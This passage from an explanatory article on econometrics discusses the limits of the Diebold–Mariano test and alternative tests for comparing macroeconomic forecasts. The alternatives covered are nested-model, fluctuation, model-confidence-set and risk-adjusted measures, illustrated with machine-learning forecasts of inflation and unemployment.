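Neither approach helps much when the differences are strongly correlated over time. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test loses power as the correlation rises, and that beyond a certain point it has no power and rejects true null hypotheses. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, the random forest's year-ahead inflation forecasts after 2021 look significantly worse than the AR(4)'s, with a statistic of −2.84. The significance is doubtful because the comparison covers only 17 quarters and the correlation between neighbouring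 differences is 0.87.

### When a few quarters carry the gain

A large average gain can fail the test if it comes from a handful of dates. Suppose a model and its benchmark have equal errors in most of n quarters, and the model gains the same amount G in each of the other k. For one-step forecasts the statistic is

DM = √[k·n / (n − k)]

The statistic does not depend on G, because a larger gain raises the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion. With 51 quarters, the statistic is 1.01 if the gain comes from one quarter, 1.79 if it comes from three, and above 1.96 only if it comes from four or more.

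The table shows results from the same study for 2007–2019. Each RMSE is relative to the AR(4)'s.

| Target and horizon | Method | Relative RMSE | DM statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | LGB+ | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | Random forest | 0.86 | 2.53 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | TabPFN | 0.72 | 1.72 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | Professional forecasters | 0.91 | 3.58 |
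| Inflation, 1 quarter | HNN | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters | Professional forecasters | 0.76 | 1.71 |

LGB+ reduced the RMSE by more than twice as much as the forest did, but its gain is less statistically significant. Its test statistic is about what it would be if the whole gain had come from three calendar quarters, which is plausible because its best forecasts came in the 2008–2009 recession.

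The study compares up to 11 methods with the AR(4) at three horizons for GDP, unemployment and inflation, which makes 93 comparisons in total. A method beat the AR(4) at the 5% level in only six of them, none for inflation. The professional forecasters did so three times, the random forest twice and TabPFN once.

### How little 51 quarters can show

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test period is too short. If HNN's true advantage equaled the measured one, a 51-quarter test would detect it only 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take four times as many quarters, or 51 years of forecasts.

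A weak test also makes significant results less reliable. Suppose a method's true advantage is so small that the expected statistic is 0.5. About 8% of tests would reject equal accuracy, and one in eleven of those rejections would favour the worse method. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) counts rejections that favour the worse method separately, as type III errors.

Samples are effectively even smaller for forecasts of extreme outcomes. Chi and colleagues forecast the 95th percentile of unemployment every month from 2000, and unemployment should exceed that forecast in only about 15 of 300 months. According to *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), the effective sample size is the number of such misses, and the Diebold–Mariano test can favour one forecast even when there are too few data to show which is better. A narrow forecast range scores well until the outcomes it should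 have covered occur. In a simulation with 250 forecasts and a target miss rate of 1%, the test favoured the narrower of two ranges in 12% of samples.

### When the benchmark sits inside the model

Many benchmarks are special cases of the models that challenge them. Take an AR(1) for inflation and a larger model that adds one predictor, x:

π(t+1) = c + φ·π(t) + β·x(t) + e(t+1)

If β is zero, the two models make the same forecast once the coefficients are known exactly. Every d(t) and its variance are then zero, so the statistic tends towards zero divided by zero. In the notes to *DMARIANO*, its program for running the test, Estima advises against using it for such nested models. Examples are an AR(1) against an AR(2), or a no-change forecast against an ARIMA model.

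When β is zero, the error in estimating it from a finite sample makes the average d negative, so the usual critical values make the test too hard for a useful predictor to pass.

Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived the correct distributions in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (2001). The distributions depend on the number of extra coefficients and on the length of the test relative to the estimation sample, so researchers need special tables of critical values. Clark and McCracken also proposed an encompassing test, which uses the average of

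benchmark error × (benchmark error − model error)

If this average is positive, the larger model contains information that the benchmark lacks.

Clark and Kenneth West found a simpler method in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2007). They add back the expected cost of estimating useless coefficients:

d*(t) = [benchmark error]² − [model error]² + [benchmark forecast − model forecast]²

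The quantity d* is exactly twice the one in the encompassing test. Researchers calculate an ordinary t statistic for the average of d* and reject the null hypothesis if it exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value. The normal distribution is only an approximation here, but it works fairly well.

Suppose inflation is 2.4%, the autoregression forecast 2.0% and the larger model 3.0%. The larger model did worse, and d is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20. But d* is +0.80, because the larger model correctly predicted that inflation would be higher than the autoregression's forecast. A significant Clark–West result therefore means that the extra predictors contain useful information, but it can occur even when the larger model forecasts less accurately, with a relative RMSE above 1.

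These results are for linear regressions fitted by least squares. HNN could in principle reproduce an autoregression, since past inflation is among its inputs, but the theory does not cover models trained with early stopping and dropout. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, instead avoid the collapse by adding a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. The researcher then doesn't need to know beforehand whether the models overlap.

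### Testing forecasts or testing models

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006), Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White compare forecasting methods as people use them, including the estimation window and the errors in the coefficients. Under their null hypothesis, a larger model can contain a useful predictor and still be only as accurate as the autoregression, because the accuracy gained from the predictor equals the accuracy lost by estimating its coefficient. Another version of their test checks whether conditions when the forecast is made, such as a high unemployment rate, predict which method will be more accurate.

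Their proof requires an estimation window of bounded length. With a 40-quarter rolling window, the estimate of β stays noisy however long the test runs, so the nested forecasts keep differing, the variance of d stays above zero, and the normal distribution applies. With an expanding window, the estimate of β approaches its true value. If that value is zero, the forecasts converge and the variance of d shrinks to zero, so the normal distribution no longer applies.

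Researchers who want an expanding window usually choose one of three ways around this:

- Apply the Diebold–Mariano test anyway and treat the forecasts as given. Agyekum does this, with the small-sample correction.
- Use the Clark–West test, if the question is whether the extra predictors matter.
- Repeat the exercise with a long rolling window and check that the conclusion holds.

Diebold (2015) argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, taken as given, and not models. The test needs only the two series of forecast errors and the assumption that the differences in their losses behave stably over time. To compare models, he prefers simpler procedures that use the full sample, because re-creating forecasts for past periods discards data and protects less against overfitting than researchers suppose.

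His argument is strong for comparing a Phillips curve with an autoregression, because a test of whether the gap's coefficient is zero can use all 60 years of data, while a replay scores only the later part. It is weaker for a network with two million parameters, because the standard full-sample tests are not available for it. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) also point out that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, because there are few of them.

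Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, ask when the test remains valid for models with very many parameters. They give two conditions:

- The researcher fits and scores the model with the same kind of error. A model fitted to squared errors but scored on absolute errors generally fails this condition.
- The model's estimates approach their best values quickly as the sample grows. For lasso, this requires that only a few predictors matter.

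Escanciano and Parra also recommend a test period that is short relative to the estimation sample, because estimation errors accumulate over the test period. The pre-pandemic test of HNN is reasonable in this respect, with 51 quarters of forecasts and about 184 quarters of data before the first forecast. But Escanciano and Parra work mainly with lasso and a model fitted once, so their results don't show that the statistical test is valid for HNN.

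### Accuracy that changes over time

A model can be more accurate than a benchmark in one decade and less accurate in the next, and the differences can cancel when averaged over both. If d averages +2 for 25 quarters and −2 for the next 25, with a standard deviation of 1.5 around those averages, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is about zero even though the methods differed in accuracy in both periods.

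Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed the fluctuation test for this case, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010). They compute the statistic over a moving window of τ periods and keep its largest absolute value:

F = max |sum of d over τ consecutive periods| / (√τ · √V)

V still comes from the full test period. In the example, √V is 2.5, and a 15-quarter window inside the first half gives a statistic of √15 × 2 / 2.5 = 3.1. This narrowly exceeds the 5% critical value of about 3.0 for a window covering 30% of the test period, so the test detects the difference. The critical value is higher than 1.96 because the researcher has searched for the largest of many values.

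*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes a trade-off in choosing the window. Very short windows, such as 10% of the test period, cause too many false rejections in small samples, while long ones miss brief differences in accuracy. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) add in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* that the fluctuation test can be unreliable when volatility changes over time, as it did for most macroeconomic series in 2020.

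They propose a version with much shorter windows and different critical values. Estimation errors have almost no effect within a short window, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the forecaster fitted the model. Applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the test shows that the survey beat autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions and roughly matched them otherwise. The test's main drawback is that it needs a large sample. Their rule of thumb for the window length is 0.3·T^0.65, where T is the number of forecasts. This gives a window of 41 periods for 2,000 forecasts but only three for 51 quarterly forecasts, which is too few to average out much noise.

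The start date of a test also matters. Starting the LGB+ test in 2010 instead of 2007 would have left out the recession forecasts behind most of the model's gain on unemployment. A researcher could also try several dates and report the most favourable. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (2012), Rossi and Atsushi Inoue calculate the test for every estimation window in a wide range and use either the largest or the average statistic, with critical values that allow for the search. This guards against finding a false difference or missing a real one because of the window chosen.

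### Many models at once

Ten independent tests at the 5% level, all of models no better than the benchmark, produce at least one false success 40% of the time. The one low p-value in the study by Agyekum and Obese, 0.097 for gradient boosting, is therefore weak evidence of a real gain. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) traces the usual remedy to Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000, which Peter Hansen later refined. The researcher resamples the loss differences many times to estimate how large the best model's gain would be by chance if no model truly beat the benchmark.

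Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason dispense with the benchmark in *The Model Confidence Set* (2011). Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with all the models, and calculate each one's average loss minus the average across models, divided by its standard error.
2. Use resampling to test whether all the models are equally accurate.
3. If the test rejects, remove the model with the largest value and return to step 1.
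4. Stop when the test no longer rejects.

In large samples, the models that remain include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Most models remain if the data are weak. If ten of twelve remain, for example, the test period is too short to rank them. The remaining models may still differ in accuracy.

### Weighing gains against the risk of large failures

The Diebold–Mariano statistic falls when gains vary, even if the variation comes from unusually good forecasts. A central bank would be unlikely to object to those, but it would object to a few very bad ones. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, Goulet Coulombe treats d(t) as the return on switching from the benchmark to the model and applies measures that investors use to evaluate funds. The table gives their values for the eight-quarter example.

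| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains | 1.13 |
| Sortino ratio | Average gain divided by the root mean square of the losses, with winning quarters counted as zero | 5.66 |
| Omega ratio | Total gains divided by total losses | 17 |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall in the running total of gains from an earlier peak | 1 |

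If the differences are uncorrelated over time, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic equals the Sharpe ratio times √n, so the Sharpe ratio adds little to the test. The Sortino and Omega ratios differ because they penalise only bad quarters.

The Edge Ratio compares each method with the best of the others at every date. It is the method's total margin over its closest rival on the dates it won, divided by its total shortfall against the winner on the dates it lost, and multiplied by the number of rivals. A method with no special information should score about 1, and a method that always finishes second scores 0.

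The table gives results for 2007–2019, relative to the AR(4).

| Target and horizon | Method | Cut in mean squared error | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | Plain network | 21% | 1.09 |
| GDP, 1 quarter | Professional forecasters | 19% | 1.80 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | LGB+ | 55% | 7.73 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | Random forest | 27% | 2.84 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | Plain network | 18% | 0.51 |
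| Unemployment, 4 quarters | Random forest | 20% | 4.82 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | HNN | 22% | 2.00 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | Professional forecasters | 25% | 1.21 |

For unemployment a year ahead, the forest and the plain network had almost the same average gain, but the network lost far more in its bad quarters. For unemployment one quarter ahead, LGB+ ranks above the forest, although the forest has the better Diebold–Mariano statistic. LGB+'s gains were concentrated in a few quarters, but it rarely lost much to the AR(4). Goulet Coulombe concludes that the professional forecasters are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, and that tree-based models and HNN offer the best balance for some targets.

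He also compares methods across five targets, two horizons and two test periods. A version of HNN reduced RMSE by 12% on average, and BART, a Bayesian ensemble of trees, reduced it by 11%. Both had a Sortino ratio of 1.62. HNN did much better when the score covered the whole range of likely outcomes. But one test period contains the other, so the 20 cases provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would. In the M4 competition, which includes 48,000 monthly series, adjusting for risk hardly changed the rankings.

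The ratios come without a significance test, and one bad quarter can dominate a Sortino ratio. Goulet Coulombe acknowledges that the results after the pandemic are only suggestive, because they cover so few quarters. The published Sharpe ratios seem to be annualised. For inflation one quarter ahead after 2021, kernel ridge regression has a ratio of 0.30, which over 17 quarters implies a DM statistic of 1.24. That is twice the 0.62 in the same table, as it would be if the ratio were annualised. The drawdowns are harder to use, because they appear to mix units. The figure for LGB+ on unemployment, 0.03, is smaller than its largest single loss must have been.

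The results for HNN need particular care. According to the study, HNN was the only model with a positive average gain on inflation one quarter ahead after 2021, but kernel ridge regression had a larger gain. HNN has by far the highest Edge Ratio in that period, 1.83, so it sometimes beat every other method by a wide margin. But the study leaves out 2020, when HNN made its worst forecasts, and a measure of the risk of large failures should include the largest one.

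A method with a good Sortino ratio in one period can have a poor one later. Before the pandemic, LGB+ had the highest ratio of any method for forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead. From 2022 to early 2025, its ratio for the same target was −0.59.
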